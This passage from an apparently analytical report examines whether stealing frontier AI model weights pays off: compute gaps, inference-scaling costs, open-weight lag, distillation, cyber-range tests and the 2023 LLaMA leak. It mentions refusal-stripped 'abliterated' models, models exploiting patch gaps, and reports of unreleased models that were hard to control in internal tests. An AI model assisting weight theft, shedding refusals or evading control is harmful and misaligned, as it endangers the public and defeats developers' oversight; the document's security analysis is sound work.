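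If the thief runs the model less efficiently than the developer, the developer's lead in copies is greater than its lead in computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives 5,601 tokens per second for each chip in one of Nvidia's newest racks, which link 72 chips together, and 3,449 for a B200. A developer with those racks would run 1.6 times as many copies per chip as a thief with B200s, so with 1,000 times as many chips it would run 1,600 times as many copies.

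The developer's lead shrinks when it uses its chips to serve customers and train new models. If a company with 100,000 chips uses 1% of them for defence while the gang uses all 100 of its chips for the attack, the company's lead falls from a thousandfold to tenfold. The hopeful argument depends on the thousandfold lead, so it holds only if the legitimate side can switch a large share of its computing to defence when it has to, and notices the attack in time to do so.

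More chips also do little to make each copy faster. When several chips share the work of writing one token, they have to exchange results at every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil calculates that past a certain point adding chips slows the model down, and that Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, reaches its top speed of about 234 tokens per second on 26 Nvidia H100 chips. None of SemiAnalysis' tests of K2.6 on B200s reached 200 tokens per second per user. A thief with four chips can run four copies at 111 tokens per second each. So when steps have to be done in sequence, such as breaking into a network and moving through it before anyone reacts, a developer with a thousand times the thief's computing power might run each copy no more than about twice as fast.

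The thief's share of computing power can also change after the theft. Karnofsky expects AI systems with human-level skills to earn money and rent more hardware, until hundreds of millions of copies become billions. At the on-demand price, each of 64 copies sharing four chips has to earn about $12 a day to cover its rent, and any surplus can pay for more copies. The legitimate developer can reinvest too, starting with 1,000 times as many copies, so the thief narrows the gap only if its computing power grows faster. If the thief's computing power doubled every month and the developer's doubled every six months, the thief would catch up in a year. But a gang that began with 100 chips would need 400,000 by then, and it would have to find companies willing to rent them out.

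## How longer reasoning changes the value of stolen weights

The cost per token doesn't tell a thief what a job will cost, because a model can spend a thousand tokens on a problem or a million. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Such a model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, which lets it break a problem into parts, correct mistakes and try other approaches. Researchers call it inference scaling when a user improves the answers by paying for more computation per task. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows how much this can help. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, 100 times more computation per question raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, by the reading of Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*

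The developer pays for training once, but whoever runs the model pays for long reasoning every time. If more of a model's ability comes from long reasoning, its weights could be worth less to a thief who wants to run a large service. This applies much less to a thief who needs a few hard problems solved.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford made this argument in February 2025, when reports from the leading companies suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. Ord supposes that training computation stays at about the level used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that developers instead use 100 times more inference per task. Stealing the weights then saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which better chips and methods cut by a factor of about four each year. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would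 be most of the total cost if the model were used as widely as the leading ones.

Suppose training costs $500 million. A state plans to spend another $500 million running the model, and a gang plans to spend $5,000.

| | State | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Running bill | $500 million | $5,000 |
| Running bill with 100 times more inference per task | $50 billion | $500,000 |
| Share of training and running costs that theft avoids | 50% | 99.999% |
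| The same share with 100 times more inference per task | 1% | 99.9% |

Ord's conclusion follows for the state, because theft would save it only 1% of the cost. The gang still avoids almost the whole cost, but it now needs $500,000, half the budget RAND assumes for an operation by a well-known criminal group. The gang's difficulty is premise C, whether it can afford to run the model at all.

In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) had softened this to "somewhat" reduce. He added that inference scaling could increase the danger from someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. With enough inference, more models become good enough for such tasks.

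### What ten times more reasoning is worth

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}.$$

Pre-training is a model's initial training on text. By this rule, ten times more inference improves a model as much as about five times ($10^{0.7}$) more pre-training.

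One source for the rule is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, so Jones could vary training and search computation separately. On the largest board, a tenfold increase in training replaced about a 15-fold increase in search. A tenfold increase in search was therefore worth $1/\log_{10} 15$, or 0.85, of a tenfold increase in training.

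In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex analysis and added four other techniques, including some used with language models. They expected that, for most language tasks, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute for inference. That is an exchange rate of 0.5 to 1, with Ord's 0.7 near the middle.

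A test on recent models gives a similar result. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared how many tokens different models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would imply an exchange rate of 0.7, matching Ord's. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which gives an exchange rate of 0.86, almost the same as Jones's. The data are limited, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

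Suppose a thief has a fixed budget of $10,000 and an ordinary answer from the stolen model costs $1.

| Spending per task | Tasks the thief can afford | Equivalent increase in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10,000 | none |
| $10 | 1,000 | 5 times |
| $100 | 100 | 25 times |
| $1,000 | 10 | 126 times |

A developer with 1,000 times the thief's computing power can do the same, starting with $10 million. If both have 10,000 tasks, the developer can spend $1,000 on each and the thief $1. With the same weights, the developer gets results that would otherwise take 126 times more pre-training. Ord notes that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training, so the developer would be slightly more than a generation ahead. Longer reasoning can therefore let a developer with more computing power regain the capability lead it lost through the theft, which supports the hopeful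 argument.

The developer loses this advantage if it has to divide its budget among more tasks than the thief does. A defender with 1,000 systems to check can spend only $10,000 on each, and a thief who attacks just one of them can match that.

Extra reasoning also stops helping at some point. Ord says that gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year he examined. If $100 is enough to get the best answer the model can give, the developer gains nothing from being able to spend $100,000.

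### Reasoning that the developer has already paid for

Ord's argument assumes that the extra inference happens when someone uses the model. A developer can also use inference during training, and the results then become part of the weights.

Ord's main example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind started with an untrained network and had it play against itself, with a search program calling the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move. The search made the play much better but required much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. DeepMind repeated this cycle, using the improved network to guide the next round of search.

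After 40 days, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search it scored 3,055, about the level of a professional. Someone who stole the final network could play at a professional level with a single calculation per move, and could add search to reach the higher rating.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that no company was known to have made the full cycle work for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning has part of the same effect. The developer pays for all the model's attempts at each problem, including the failures, and a thief gets the weights trained on them.

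The computation used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Ord suggests that it added about 1% to the computation used in pre-training for OpenAI's o1 and perhaps 10% for its successor, o3. These figures are Ord's illustrations, since OpenAI removed the numbers from its chart. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

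A model trained with more reinforcement learning also costs a thief less to run. By Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to do equally well. On a programming test and a science test, o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5. If both ratios held for the same job, a thief with GPT-5's weights would need about a ninth as many tokens as a thief with o1's. A thief can't always make up the difference by running an older model for longer, because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning. In one early case, Ord found that it let a model use chains about 30 times longer.

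Ord doubts that developers can continue this for long. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. If Ord is right, further gains will have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which users pay for, and his argument about theft becomes stronger again.

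### What hard problems cost in 2026

ARC-AGI is a series of tests made of puzzles that people can solve without special training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the puzzles in the second version, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The third version consists of unfamiliar games, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on it in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses, which are the software connecting the model to the test. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations.

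| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Keeps earlier reasoning | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with the reasoning setting at "none". The better harness helped more here than longer reasoning did, and it cost less. A thief wouldn't get the harness with the weights, but writing a substitute may not be very hard, because a thief who runs the model can save all of its stored reasoning, which OpenAI's customers can't read.

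Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how models performed on much harder problems with a fixed budget. The 68 problems were posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved in August 2026. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

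Epoch AI then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

The last three problems cost more than $300 each time, so the original limit would have ruled them out. But spending more didn't help with most of the other problems, on which Astra failed in all 172 attempts. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, so the cost of a successful attempt is a poor guide to what a thief would have to spend. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve ten other problems would have cost roughly $2,000. If OpenAI left out problems that Astra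 tried and couldn't solve, the true cost was higher.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI's list doesn't give the cost of solutions found elsewhere, so it can't show whether they needed a better model or just more computing.

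Epoch AI measured spending at the prices OpenAI charges, but a thief would pay only the running cost. Willison gives Astra's price as $50 per million output tokens, so $300 buys at most six million. If four copies of Kimi K2.6 shared the four rented chips described earlier, each could generate six million tokens in 15 hours, and its share of the rent would be about $117. With 64 copies sharing the chips, each would take 52 hours, and its share would be about $25. Astra could cost more to run, because it may be much larger than K2.6 and long contexts leave room for fewer copies. Even at ten times these costs, a gang could afford many attempts.

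### Whether the high costs last

Ord expects long reasoning to remain a burden because its cost, unlike that of training, can't be paid once and shared among all users. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models give longer answers. But it argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

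Its evidence comes from FrontierMath, an earlier set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

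Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is much higher, at a 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests. It is also much less stable, since a weighted average of the same data gives 32,000-fold, and dropping the group of results that includes o1 reduces that to 27-fold. Epoch AI's range seems safer, though Epoch AI warns that cheap models may do better on tests than in real work, and that there is probably a limit to how small a capable model can be.

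Epoch AI also doubts that reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Ord says. His 10,000-fold figure relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and better training methods may have improved the returns since then. In one set of small experiments, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one for the same increase in computation.

Epoch AI's argument about costs is more convincing for anyone who can switch to the newest model, which a thief can't do without stealing again. Cheaper chips and better serving software reduce the cost of running stolen weights, but the thief doesn't get the savings from training models that are smaller or reason more briefly. The thief's cost for a given job will therefore fall more slowly than the developer's.

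A model may also cost more to run simply because it is doing a larger task. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates models that think longer about the same task from models that use more computation because they are completing larger tasks. According to another Redwood post, leading models do the longest tasks they can complete half the time for about 3% of what it would cost to pay a person, and that share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. At that rate, a job for which a skilled person would charge $2,000 would cost about $60 with a model.

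### Which jobs a thief can afford

Long reasoning is most useful to a thief when a computer can check the answer and failed attempts do no harm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%, and at $1 each they cost $300. For jobs like this, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests, Villalobos and Atkinson found that up to a million times more inference could replace about a thousand times more training. Looking for flaws in a copy of someone else's software can be this kind of job, because the thief can test each idea in private. The search costs even less if a flaw in any of a hundred programs will do, since the thief can give up on the hard ones. The Erdős results suggest that a thief who needs one particular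 problem solved could spend a great deal and get nothing.

Repeated attempts are much less useful when each one has consequences. A failed attempt to enter a live network may alert its owner, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and time. Villalobos and Atkinson also expect smaller gains on tasks that depend on specific facts, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

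Ord's argument applies best to jobs that need long reasoning millions of times a day. Suppose a state uses stolen weights to read 100 million private messages a day at one cent each, for a daily bill of $1 million. If every message needed 100 times more reasoning, the bill would be $100 million a day, and the savings on training would hardly matter. But the state could read every message quickly and reason at length only about the most suspicious 0.1%, which would raise the bill to $1.1 million. Ord notes that users can adjust inference to the task in this way. So even a very large job is expensive only if most of its parts are hard.

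A would-be thief might also download a weaker model instead of stealing one, and let it reason for longer. By Ord's rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 27 times more inference to do as well, which is affordable for a small job. This works better for easy jobs than for hard ones. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. The comparison covers only two models and two reasoning settings, but it suggests that a thief with a hard job can't easily make up for a weaker model by paying for more reasoning.

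## How quickly stolen weights lose their value

A stolen file stays the same after the theft, while the models a thief could get lawfully keep improving. Premise D is that the stolen model still stays useful long enough to matter. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have mostly been four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The advantage from stealing a model its developer already sells therefore probably lasts less than a year. But the old model can still do whatever harm it could do when it was new, and a substitute for a model its developer never releases may take much longer to appear.

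### The gain from theft over time

The gain from theft is the difference between the stolen model and the best one the thief could have had without stealing:

$$G(t) = S - B(t)$$

Here $S$ is the ability of the stolen model, and $B(t)$ is the ability of the thief's best alternative $t$ months after the theft. $S$ can rise a little if the thief writes better agent tools, but $B$ rises whenever the thief can download, train or buy access to a better model. A gang's best alternative is usually an open-weight model, while a state's may be the best model its own companies have made.

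Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. If a gang had stolen GPT-5's weights that day, its gain would have shrunk as follows.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | GPT-5's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.2 |
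| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | −1.6 |

After eight and a half months, the gang could have downloaded a better model than the one it stole. The scores have margins of error of several points, so Kimi K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5 in January. Meta's later free models were also better than the LLaMA models whose weights leaked in 2023.

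The thief also has to be able to run the substitute. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gives a set-up with at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A gang with one server might therefore keep its gain for longer if the stolen model fits on that server, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

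Closed models overtake one another faster than free models catch up with them. Six models led the index in turn between August 2025 and April 2026, according to the scores in Epoch AI's table. GPT-5 led for 103 days, two others led for only 14, and the average was 43. A state that steals weights to have the world's best model can expect to have it for about six weeks. This hardly affects a gang, because the new leader is also closed and the gang can't download it.

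### How far free models lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

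Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they lag closed models by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in a little over a year. That seems doubtful because the gap has widened slightly by Epoch AI's measure, which put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

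Hacking skill matters more to many thieves than general ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first comparison of open-weight and frontier models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

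The free models were also cheaper to use. A 100-million-token attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Other measurements of hacking skill give similar lags. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry compared closed models with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release.

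| Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Attacks on simulated networks | nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, by length of task | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
| Hacking, several tests combined | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
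| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

Open models differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran in July, including one of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Yet in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known flaws and came third, behind the same two, at developing attacks. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, chose the models for the second comparison.

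In November the testing company Vals compared a free DeepSeek model with Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks on average and Daybreak 81%. A gang that finds the free model good enough has little reason to steal Daybreak.

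Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. The index also leaves out models with too few public results, and developers don't always release their best models.

### What it costs to train an equal

Instead of waiting for a free model, a rival developer can train its own. If better methods halve the cost every $h$ months, an equally capable model costs

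$$R(t) = R_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

after $t$ months, where $R_0$ is the cost on the day of the theft.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. RAND's estimate of a halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold fall each year, while Ord's figure, which includes cheaper chips, is about fourfold. The training estimates in Epoch AI's table provide a rough check by showing how much less computation a later model needed to reach the same score.

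| Earlier model | Later model with a higher ECI score | Time between them | Fall in training computation | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | 6.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GLM-4.7 | 10 months | 7.5-fold | 11.5-fold |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | under 7 months | 86-fold | about 3,000-fold |

The last rate is not credible. If Epoch AI's estimate, which it marks as speculative, is right, the rate mostly reflects the enormous amount of computation xAI used for the score Grok 4 achieved. Comparing two models also mixes progress in methods with differences between developers, and it credits the later developer with anything learned from the earlier model.

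At the more believable rates, the cost of matching a model with a $500 million training run would fall like this:

| Time after the theft | Halving every 8 months | Fourfold a year | 11.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | $250 million | $198 million | $98 million |
| 16 months | $125 million | $79 million | $19 million |
| 24 months | $63 million | $31 million | $4 million |

If a rival's only alternative were to train its own model, stolen weights would save it a large sum for more than a year at the two slower rates. These sums cover only the final training run. But once somebody publishes an equally good model, the rival no longer has to train one.

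### Distillation as the cheaper substitute

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, can be cheaper still. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were doing this on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A White House memo repeated the accusation in April. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

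In September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also listed which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

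Sources disagree about how much this helped the companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies concluded from the scale of the distillation that it is central to the companies' work. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, expresses doubt that distillation explains how Chinese developers keep up. According to the article, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, comparing release dates makes Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than they are.

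The reported quantities are small compared with a full training run. Ten billion tokens would cost only $500,000, even at $50 per million, the price of GPT-6 Astra's output. They would be 0.03% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, so the companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere. Distillation could still matter a great deal in later training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to reason through a problem or use tools.

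Developers have found distillation hard to stop. A US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a flaw in how OpenAI compressed long conversations. Researchers at the security firm Xint used the flaw to move one model's hidden reasoning into another, a technique that could make distillation cheaper.

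Distillation copies less than theft does. The White House memo claimed only that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". A rival can't collect answers that the model refuses to give, which may be one reason Kimi K3 did so badly at developing attacks. The rival also needs a capable model of its own to start from and the chips to retrain it. Distillation is therefore an alternative to theft for a company or a state, but not for most gangs. Gangs benefit later if the company publishes the distilled model.

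The measured lags already include whatever distillation contributes to open-weight models. If American developers prevented distillation and the lag grew from four months to a year, stolen weights would keep their value for longer, and thieves would have more reason to steal them.

### What an overtaken model can still do

Events in 2026 support Nevo's point that a model can still do harm after better ones appear. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with Firefox. Mozilla publishes its security fixes before users receive them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By Barry's measure, this model was more than half a year behind the frontier. Axios also reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents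 behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Better defences can make an old model useless, as a patch does to a hacking tool. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong protections and no deliberate route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168. A thief would probably have failed against this network with GPT-5.6 Sol's weights but might well have succeeded with GPT-6 Astra's.

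The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because no person or AI system was watching for intruders, AISI had turned off one Windows protection, and a set-up error let the models skip a stage. These weaknesses weaken the evidence that the Astra models could break into a real company, but they make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more reassuring. But most real networks are less carefully built, and the older model could still break into many of them.

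AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities. A theft takes this time away. Suppose that open models match a new closed model six months after its release. The table shows how long criminals can use the closed model's abilities against weaknesses that defenders haven't yet repaired, depending on how long repairs take.

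| Time defenders need | Without theft | With theft on the day of release | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |

If the lag is $L$ months and defenders need $D$ months, the theft adds the smaller of the two to the time defenders are exposed. It never adds more than $L$, because after that criminals would have had an equally good model anyway. But when $D$ is less than $L$, the theft defeats a defence that would otherwise have worked completely, and the hopeful argument depends on this case. Three months may also be long enough for one serious attack.

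For a danger that defenders can do little about, such as some biological weapons, $D$ may be many years. The theft then creates the danger a few months before open models would have created it anyway. This assumes that developers publish open models with the dangerous abilities intact, and that downloaders can remove the refusals as easily as thieves can. The second assumption seems safe, since CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed their refusals.

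### Models with no public substitute

All the measured lags start from the day a developer releases a model. If a thief takes the model four months before release, and free models match it six months after release, the thief's advantage lasts ten months.

An unusually large advance also takes longer to match. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will need 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

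The gap is probably even wider for models that developers have decided not to release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Some employees want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones.

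OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurts its own interests.

The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, so outsiders can't tell how many months ahead these models are. But there is some public evidence that they are ahead. An unreleased model helped produce the proofs that OpenAI published in October, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

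If a company never releases a model, rivals can't buy its answers to train on, and criminals can't use a customer's account. Unless they steal the weights, they have to wait until another developer publishes a model that is as good. That could take very long if other developers also decide that such models are too dangerous to publish. Withholding a model therefore protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also makes the weights more valuable to a thief. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

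The thief would also face defenders who had never used a model as capable as the stolen one, because companies and governments prepare with the models that developers make available to them. Zero Energy withstood attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra defeated it every time. A stolen unreleased model could have a similar advantage over networks that withstand every model on the market.

Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would improve its security after discovering the theft. A thief in that position would do best to wait for a model that is far ahead of anything on sale. A thief who stays hidden in the developer's network can instead copy each new model as soon as the developer finishes training it.

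## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and other leaks of model weights

In March 2023, a week after Meta announced its LLaMA models, somebody uploaded them to a file-sharing network. No other leak of weights from a large developer is as well documented publicly. Within a month, people outside Meta were running LLaMA on laptops and had turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. But the largest LLaMA model was far behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released also in March, and in July Meta released a better model for free. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so this section uses LLaMA and a few smaller cases as substitutes.

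### How LLaMA got out

Meta's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023), describes four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta intended them for researchers who lacked the computing power to train their own. It published the code for running the models, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta decided on each application individually, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

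On Friday 3 March, a torrent of the LLaMA weights appeared on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop, someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page for the LLaMA code. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

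The following Monday, as Nellis reported for Reuters, Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. It also asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and later asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a script that downloaded them. Both sites complied, but Meta could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own computers.

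The uploader was probably someone Meta had approved, or someone who got the files from such a person. If so, the leak did not require a break-in.

### What the weights had cost Meta

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the chip time for each model but no price. The costs below use $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek later assumed for its own chips.

| Model | GPU-hours (Nvidia A100) | Cost at $2 an hour |
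|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82,432 | $165,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 135,168 | $270,000 |
| LLaMA-33B | 530,432 | $1.06 million |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,022,362 | $2.04 million |
| All four | 1,770,394 | $3.54 million |

These are the costs of the final training runs. Touvron and colleagues also estimate that they used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the models. If the chips ran constantly, that comes to about 7.5 million GPU-hours, or $15 million. The paper's estimate of the electricity used implies only 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million. The final runs therefore took between 24% and 30% of the total computing, a larger share than OpenAI's final runs took in 2024.

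LLaMA was cheap to train by the standards of the time. GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train, according to the estimate Nevo cites, or 38 times as much as LLaMA-65B.

### LLaMA on a laptop

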